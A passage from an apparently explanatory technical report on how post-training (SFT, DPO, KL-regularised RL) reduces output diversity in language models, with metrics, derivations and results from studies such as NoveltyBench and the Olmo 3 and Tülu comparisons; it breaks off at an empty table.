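A worthless story therefore adds nothing, however unusual. Their pairwise formula for programs is less strict, because it treats a working program and a failed one as different. A set of eight copies of one working program and eight failures would score 0.53, while 16 copies of that program would score 0.

*NoveltyBench* combines quality and variety in a utility score for a user who reads answers in order and may stop after any of them:

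utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which the researchers set at 0.8. The term newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't, and uᵢ is its quality on a scale from 1 to 10. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.24, while ten different answers of quality 5 score 5. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.74 different answers out of ten on average, against 2.88 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81.

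Karouzos and colleagues measure the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a problem, then among only the correct ones. The difference between the two shows how much of the variety came from mistakes. Pass@k can't show this because it doesn't measure how varied the correct answers are.

### Sample size, length and embedding model

Suppose a model has three equally likely ideas. Four draws will include 2.4 distinct ideas on average, and 16 draws will include almost exactly three. The count goes up, but the number of distinct ideas per draw falls from 0.60 to 0.19. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers, so its maximum is higher for larger sets.

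Filtering answers for quality can leave models with unequal sample sizes. If one model produces 14 valid answers and another produces six, comparing the share of unique ideas among valid answers penalises the first model for producing more valid answers. Shypula and colleagues adopted a pairwise measure partly for this reason. A simpler precaution is to draw equal numbers of valid answers from each model.

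Answer length needs checking even when the measure of variety doesn't count words, because an instruction meant to increase variety may also change how much a model writes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that median length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original across five rewordings of a prompt. The rewording that increased variety the most produced the shortest answers, so longer answers could not explain that increase.

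The choice of embedding model can also change the outcome. In tests by Su and colleagues, mean pairwise distance with the MiniLM model was poor at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly items were spread. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with E5 it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting the number of topics. As the researchers expected, an embedding model designed to represent writing style could not track differences in meaning.

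### Why a similarity score needs a comparison group

An average similarity of 0.7 doesn't show that answers are too alike, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, all of which raise similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured this effect in responses from 43 models. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, a threshold central to a dispute over whether different models give the same answers.

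This also affects the Vendi score. If 16 answers express 16 different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only 3.9, so a score near four does not necessarily mean there are about four ideas.

Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas are a much better baseline than answers to unrelated prompts. But in this study, language models wrote both sets of answers, so a writing style they share could account for part of the 0.7. Human answers to the same prompt are needed to show whether models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is an old and common human metaphor, so a model that uses it often may be reproducing a human habit.

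In *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 chosen prompts themselves. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they named seven different people. GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of the five replies that the paper prints. The eight researchers worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers.

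Even a human baseline has to suit the question. One person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, while eight people may name eight different cars. Comparing a model's repeated answers with those of a group tests whether the model reflects the variety in a population, which users don't always want. Recruiting the group is also harder than it used to be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues ran a pilot with online workers but did not use the results as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

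### How well automatic scores match human judgement

Tevet and Berant devised two tests for measures of diversity in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). In the first, a model generated sets of answers at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and a good measure should rise with temperature. In the second, people wrote five answers with content as different as possible, then picked one and reworded it five times. A good measure should score the five original answers higher than the five rewordings, although the wording varies in both sets. The table gives rank correlations for replies in online conversations, including results that Stasaski and Hearst added later.

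| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with varied content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Mean embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score, weighted by classifier confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature better than people did but was poor at detecting varied content. Tevet and Berant take this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording. The other automatic measures came close to human ratings on varied content, and their scores are too similar to rank them. The gap was larger on story endings, where people scored 0.85 and embedding distance scored 0.77. People also scored higher on replies, 0.7 against 0.6, when the researchers selected sets in which distinct-n did not indicate how varied the content was.

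Implications seem to matter most in the contradiction score. Stasaski and Hearst found that the number of implications alone had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, about as strong as the 0.64 for the confidence-weighted score. The number of contradictions alone had a correlation of 0.46. The classifier may therefore be more useful for spotting repeated answers than for finding opposed ones.

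Human ratings also have problems. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that people struggled with sets of more than ten answers and gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. In the main study, they therefore had raters score quality separately and told them to ignore it when judging diversity.

The *NoveltyBench* classifier scores a matching pair higher than a non-matching pair about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on the 100 test pairs is 79% according to the main text but 71% according to the appendix, so a difference of less than one idea between two models should be treated with caution. On other prompts, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that cosine similarity scored the matching pair higher 73% of the time, although a language model rather than people decided which pairs shared an idea.

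They argue that nobody has yet validated a measure of semantic similarity at the scale and on the kinds of prompts where researchers now use such measures. Asking a language model to rate similarity doesn't solve this problem, because models tend to be biased toward text like their own and their ratings change with the wording of the instructions.

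## Why preference tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate a model's outputs

Researchers can calculate, without sampling any outputs, the distribution over answers that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if training were perfect. With common settings, that distribution puts almost all the probability on one kind of answer, even when others are nearly as good. Supervised fine-tuning on few sources, DPO and the format of chat prompts can also narrow a model's outputs, each in a different way.

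### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and R(y) is the reward. The distribution that maximises J is

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to give R(y) = β log [p\*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

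J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. Training with a KL penalty therefore pushes p toward p\*.

This formula is well known. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to ask whether the target is varied in the first place. If it isn't, more computing power and better optimisation will only bring the model closer to a narrow distribution. Their analysis compares two answers, because Z then drops out:

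p\*(y₁) / p\*(y₂) = [p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β)

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The table shows how much more likely the higher-reward answer is at the optimum.

| β | Better answer is likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
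| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if a reward model scores one coffee joke slightly higher than another, even by mistake, the target is a model that in practice never produces the second joke.

If two answers earn the same reward, so that R(y₁) = R(y₂), the exponential is 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. For example, if a reference model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, solves it by geometry 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 68%, then the optimum with β at 0.1 is 93.7% algebra and 6.2% geometry, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1. Lowering β removes the few remaining errors but doesn't change that ratio.

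This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Geometry is three times as common as before, but the correct answers are exactly as varied among themselves as they were in the reference model. The objective here preserves an existing imbalance but doesn't create one. So if supervised fine-tuning has already made one approach dominant in the reference model, reinforcement learning with equal rewards does nothing to reverse that.

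When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward answer would be about ten billion times more likely than the other. A value of β that makes one pair of answers equally likely will generally not do so for another pair.

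The researchers also asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. Over a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. It was usually 1, which was the likelier answer before training. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because the optimum should have kept the original ratio, and some runs settled on the less likely number. The path that training takes must therefore matter as well as its target. (A change to the rewards, called MARA, kept both numbers in many runs.)

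### Why forward KL is not a remedy by itself

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p_ref), which averages over the answers of the model being trained. Forward KL, KL(p_ref ‖ p), averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so switching to forward KL looks like an obvious way to keep variety. Karouzos and colleagues list forward KL among the changes to the training algorithm that appear necessary, but they didn't test it.

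According to GX-Chen and colleagues, these descriptions are reliable only when a model is too simple to match its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL stretches the curve over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. With a forward KL penalty, the target is

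p\*(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they still keep their reference ratio.

Unequal rewards still concentrate the target distribution under a forward penalty, though less than under a reverse penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, a forward penalty with β = 0.01 gives the better answer 95% of the probability, compared with 99.995% for the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives it 99.5%. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of optimum and shows that switching to forward KL is equivalent to keeping reverse KL and transforming the rewards in a way that preserves their order. In the example with β = 0.01, the transformation shrinks the reward gap from 0.1 to 0.03.

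Adding a forward KL penalty also differs from minimising the forward KL divergence from a target distribution p\*. GX-Chen and colleagues show that minimising that divergence would amount to supervised fine-tuning on samples from p\*. If p\* is concentrated, the model would learn a concentrated distribution.

### Typicality bias

In preference tuning, the rewards reflect people's judgements, and people may prefer text that feels familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is:

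R(y) = quality(y) + α log p_ref(y)

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum adds a factor of exp(α log p_ref(y) / β), which is the same as p_ref(y) to the power α/β. The result is

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power. Those probabilities would keep the same ratios as in the reference model if there were no bias, but the bias shifts them further toward answers that were already common. The effect is like sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α/β), except that training builds it into the model.

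Take four equally good answers, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, so that the power is 6.7.

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum with typicality bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 86.6% |
| B | 30% | 12.6% |
| C | 20% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 0.008% |

Five draws from the reference model would all be the same about 1% of the time, compared with about 49% for five draws from the optimum.

The formula assumes that the same model defines typicality and serves as the reference for the penalty. If the reference is instead an SFT version of the base model, its probabilities keep a power of 1 and are multiplied by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The argument doesn't apply to RLVR when a program alone decides the reward.

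To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether a base model's probabilities predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds that raters preferred an answer by 1.42 to 1.47. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

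These estimates of α can't be put directly into the formula, although the example above did so with 0.57. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the difference in the total is 100 times the difference in the average, so an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.057, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.95, and answer A would rise from 40% to only 41%. A much smaller β would make the effect large again. The two measures also treat length differently, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability but not necessarily the average.

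Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. An answer to which a base model assigns a high probability may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would have good reason to prefer it. The test shows that raters tend to prefer more typical answers among equally correct ones, as typicality bias predicts, but it can't show how much of that preference is bias.

A second test covered four other preference datasets and five base models. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model, with the lowest percentages for a dataset of summaries that people had judged. The pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The evidence for some preference for typical text is fairly consistent, but nobody can yet calculate from it how much of a real model's lost variety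 this bias explains.

### Training on expected reward alone

Some recipes, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, have no KL penalty, so the objective is only the expected reward. If one answer earns a higher reward than all the others, the optimal policy gives it all the probability, even if the difference is small.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives the example of a model that can complete "We had a" with "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5). Under a common training algorithm, the score for "wedding" rises without limit. The post attributes this to how the algorithm estimates how much better than expected each choice was. Some commenters instead blamed a fixed learning rate or too little exploration. In a footnote, the post's main author says they later came to see RLHF as less responsible for mode collapse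 in language models than they had thought.

If several answers tie for the best reward, every way of dividing the probability among them has the same expected reward. The objective doesn't favour one division over another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training will nevertheless collapse onto one of them. They analyse a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with a softmax over one score for each. Gradient ascent raises the score of outcome i at a rate of pᵢaᵢ, where the advantage aᵢ is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. It follows that

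d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because the model samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. Sinha and colleagues conclude that, even when rewards are equal, a small initial lead must grow until one outcome has all the probability.

Their equation contradicts the simplest version of that claim. If every outcome earns the same reward, that reward is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the model's probabilities don't change. The model can drift between equally good outcomes only if a worse outcome keeps the average below the best reward.

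Suppose outcomes A and B earn 1 and outcome C earns 0, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The ratio of A to B grows because 0.5 × 0.2 is greater than 0.3 × 0.2. But as C becomes rarer, the average reward approaches 1, so both advantages shrink. Solving the equations numerically gives these approximate values, with time in arbitrary units.

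| Probability of C | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 570 |

In this idealised model, the drift never stops, so A would eventually take over. But it slows so much that reducing C from 1% to 0.1% takes about eight times as long as reducing it from 20% to 1%. The paper leaves out this slowdown. It describes a feedback loop that strengthens even if the advantage stays constant, but the advantage can't stay constant while the good outcomes are taking over.

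The drift also depends on the update rule. With the same expected-reward objective, a rule that changed each outcome's log-probability in proportion to its advantage would preserve the ratio of A to B. Sinha and colleagues found a mechanism that reduces variety among equally good answers, but it comes from how gradient updates work with softmax scores. Expected reward alone doesn't make this loss inevitable.

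They also ran an experiment in which a program moved through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to endpoint A and seven to endpoint B, so A would receive 83% of the visits if all paths were equally likely. The program was trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a bonus for randomness. After training, A received nearly 100% of the visits, although the program had found both endpoints early on. Sinha and colleagues prevent this with inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs.

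A KL penalty with any β above zero gives training a single optimum, where A and B have the same ratio as in the reference model. The penalty pulls the model back towards that ratio in proportion to β. While wrong answers are still common and β is small, the drift can be stronger than this pull, so a model whose training stops early may be more concentrated than it would be at the optimum. This may explain the runs that gave only 1 or only 2, where badly formatted replies corresponded to outcome C. Random variation in small batches could explain why some runs settled on 2.

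*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives a nonzero probability to every action the reference model might take, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true if collapse means that an action's probability falls to exactly zero. But the theorem also allows an answer to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is so low that no user will ever see that answer.

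Leaving out the penalty might even increase variety in some cases. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without it, a model can return to answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed, as long as those answers earn a reward. They base this on a small increase in variety during one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stages, but they did not compare that stage with and without a penalty.

### Supervised fine-tuning on few sources

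Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but it also has a target, the distribution of the example answers. The loss for an example answer y is −log p(y), which falls as y becomes more likely, regardless of how likely other good answers are. If each prompt has one example answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time. Models don't usually reach that point, because they learn patterns that apply to many prompts, but they do learn how much the examples vary.

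Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the examples to the model. Fine-tuning can be "mass-covering" and still reduce variety, because it covers only what the examples contain. If 90% of the example bear stories open with an old bear walking through a forest, a model that fits them perfectly will open 90% of its own that way.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think line to its fine-tuning answers, which came from two models they describe as having related training histories, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with answers from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and some of the variety came back. The wider set of sources may have helped, but the new data also removed the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software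 functions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

### How DPO moves probability

DPO is based on the same optimum as RLHF, but it replaces the reward with β log [p(y) / p_ref(y)], which at the optimum differs from the reward only by a constant. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ(β × {log [p(w) / p_ref(w)] − log [p(l) / p_ref(l)]})

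where σ is the function that turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one becomes a tenth as likely, the loss improves although both have lost probability. *MaPPO* (2025) cites several analyses which found that DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair.

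Softmax determines where the probability taken from a rejected answer goes. When a gradient step pushes that answer down, it raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The table shows the effect of one large step on a model with four possible answers.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 44% |
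| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Pushing down the common answer A spreads probability out, but pushing down the rare answer D concentrates it on A. D loses less than one percentage point, while A gains eight, mostly from B and C, which weren't in the training pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern in DPO, where this "squeezing effect" is stronger when the rejected answer was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in an ordinary statistical classifier, so it isn't specific to language models or to DPO.

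DPO has a partial safeguard, a factor in its gradient that shrinks as the model learns to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that this factor is often too weak to stop updates on rejected answers that the model already finds very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the update only for those answers, because many other rejected answers still provide useful information.

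How much DPO reduces variety also depends on the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues found that it reduced variety more in Olmo 3's Instruct line than in its Think line. They attribute this to the Think model already being so concentrated that both answers in a preference pair were close to its usual output, which left DPO little variety to remove. They inferred this from the variety of the outputs and did not measure the gradients.

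### Chat templates

An instruction-tuned model normally receives a user's request inside a chat template, which adds special markers for the start of the text and for the user's and assistant's turns. Because the template appears throughout fine-tuning, it can become a cue for the style of answer the model learned there. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the prompt format while keeping the model's weights fixed.

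In one experiment, five instruction-tuned models did the same tasks with the full template and with the bare instruction. The bare instruction produced more varied outputs in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the mean embedding distance between completions of short everyday stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, 1,024 requests for a random news headline produced mostly science stories with the template, and a mix of sport, health, politics and other topics without it.

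The special markers explain only part of the difference. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones in the same layout, or used only the plain words "user" and "assistant", the answers still varied less than with the bare instruction. With the full template, the model's next-token distributions also had lower entropy early in the answer, so it settled on a direction sooner. This fits janus's earlier observation that question-and-answer formats made a tuned model's replies less varied.

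Karouzos and colleagues tested a different change, suppressing the model's reasoning before its answer, and concluded that lost variety lies in a model's weights and not in its output format. Their conclusion seems to conflict with these results, but both findings can be true if fine-tuning stores a narrow style of answering in the weights and the chat template activates it.

Removing the template can hurt performance on some tasks. Yun and colleagues found that keeping the format used in fine-tuning was important for school maths problems and for instructions with strict formatting requirements, but made little difference on tests of knowledge. The diversity scores in their main comparison also included bad answers, so some of the extra variety may come from off-task replies. People who use a model through a hosted chat service usually can't remove the template, because the service adds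 it.

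## Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

Post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models in most comparisons. In the most detailed one, the final models kept about a third of the base model's variety in content. Results differ on which training stage removes the most variety, and on a few tests a post-trained model matches or beats its base model.

### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

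Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They sampled 16 answers at temperature 1 for each of 500 prompts. They measured differences in wording using expectation-adjusted n-grams, differences in content using embedding distance, and logical disagreement using an NLI classifier.

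They applied each measure in two ways. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 answers to one prompt, averaged over all prompts. Cross-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts, taking one answer per prompt. A model that always summarises a given post in the same way, but summarises different posts differently, has no per-input diversity but high cross-input diversity. A model that brings up the same themes whatever the prompt scores low on cross-input diversity.

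RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity, the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. Cross-input diversity, the variety among its answers to different prompts, fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF models also gave better answers than the SFT models, as judged by GPT-4, including on inputs unlike their training data, such as news articles when they had been trained on Reddit posts.

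The diversity results compare RLHF with SFT rather than with the base model, so they can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In the instruction task, all the example answers used for SFT came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The SFT model may have learned some of RLHF's narrowness from those answers, in which case the comparison understates how much RLHF reduces diversity.

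In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through each step of a controlled fine-tuning process. They separately measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and how varied its finished outputs are. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. Researchers who look only at token probabilities may therefore attribute the loss of diversity to a different stage than those who compare whole answers.

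### Random integers

Lost variety is easier to recognise in tasks with a known ideal distribution. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It compared the base model with Meta's Instruct version and with Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning stage.

Each model had to pick a random integer from 0 to 10, one per request, until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. All the post-trained models chose 7 far more often than other numbers, and the Instruct version chose it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the distance from an even spread, was at least roughly ten times as high for the post-trained models as for the base models. Of the four post-trained models,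 the SFT version spread its answers most evenly. People also favour 7 when they try to pick a number at random, so post-training may have strengthened a human habit that the base models had learned in a milder form.

Raising the temperature didn't remove the difference. For the 8B models, West and Potts increased each post-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, and they concluded that the higher temperature had moved more probability to invalid outputs.

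Asking for ten random integers in a single reply changed the results. The table shows the chi-squared values, and a lower value means a more even distribution.

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tülu 3, final | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

At 70B, all three Tülu models spread their answers more evenly across the eleven numbers than the base model did. But each reply listed ten numbers, and an even spread overall doesn't make each list random. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while every post-trained model's most often had none. Avoiding repeats evens out the totals because each reply then covers ten of the eleven numbers. The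 larger Tülu models are therefore better at covering the options, but the base model is better at imitating a random process.

### Games and poems

Being predictable is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that would beat the most likely one. In a version of hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and a similar program searched the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

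| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

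The base model did best in every column, though the SFT version came close at rock-paper-scissors. At 70B, the SFT version lost slightly fewer rounds than the base model (47.7% against 49.4%), but it also won fewer. The post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. These scores measure how exploitable the models are, not how well they would do in an ordinary game, because a human opponent can't read a model's probabilities.

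The researchers asked the 70B base model, the final Tülu model and the Instruct version for four-line poems on four everyday topics, collecting five poems from each model per topic. Online raters compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but the median rank of its poems for preference was only 10.5 out of 15.

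All five of the Instruct version's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly". Raters compared poems in pairs, so the ratings don't measure this kind of repetition across a set. Each poem also appeared in only about eight comparisons for each quality.

In these tests, the post-trained models received instructions in a chat template, while the base model received plain text, sometimes worded slightly differently. Yun and colleagues found that a template alone can make the same model's answers less varied, so the format may account for part of the gap.

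### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers were at every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero versions. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and contested topics, and most had 500 prompts. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and removed any reasoning before measuring the final answers.

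The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The −38 in the Instruct row is the net result of two rounds of SFT. Instruct training started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62 points, and restored about 24 of them. Nobody knows how much variety the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data.

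The averages also combine very different results across tasks. DPO lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what programs do, but by only 2 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. On GSM8K, DPO raised the line's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

RL-Zero's 93% is an average over its six versions. Among the four original versions, the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of base diversity, while the one trained on code kept 88%. Most of these models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. On GSM8K they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model judging stories preferred RL-Zero to the base model only about half the time, but preferred Think and Instruct to it more than 97% of the time.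 RL-Zero may have stayed varied partly because its training changed so little.

One later RL-Zero version is an exception. Training on code raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers to those problems were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied than the base model's correct ones.

Wording also became more varied while content narrowed on some tasks other than stories. Across the 15 tasks, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models, while the average score for varied wording rose from 0.43 to 0.58 in the Think model. The wording score rose on ten tasks and fell on five, including GSM8K and both coding tests.

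### The effect of a matched temperature

Using a temperature of 0.6 for all the models makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at 1.0, with top-p at 0.7. Its embedding distance was 11% lower on average at 0.6 than at 1.0, a small difference compared with the 62% lost in Think's SFT stage.

Temperature is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, but the check covered only the base model and changed two settings at once. The effect of a lower temperature depends on how a model spreads its probability, so the post-trained models could have lost more or less than 11%.

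### Answering without reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think models' reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, so they think the narrowness lies in the weights.

Their results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity score doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles, where the base model scored 0.28, and from 0.09 to 0.17 on another, where the base model scored 0.45. On the other 12 tasks, it changed by less than 0.06.

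Some of the variety in summaries may have come from worse answers. On Reddit posts, a language model judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it. Switching off the reasoning also lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, so it is a poor way to get variety from these models. But the test doesn't rule out an effect of reasoning on every task, and it didn't measure how varied the reasoning itself was.

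### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually score lower on diversity, because there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the diversity of correct answers separately, on six tasks whose answers a program could check. If post-training reduced diversity only by removing errors, the correct answers would be as varied after it as before.

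The table applies this to the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of loss remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
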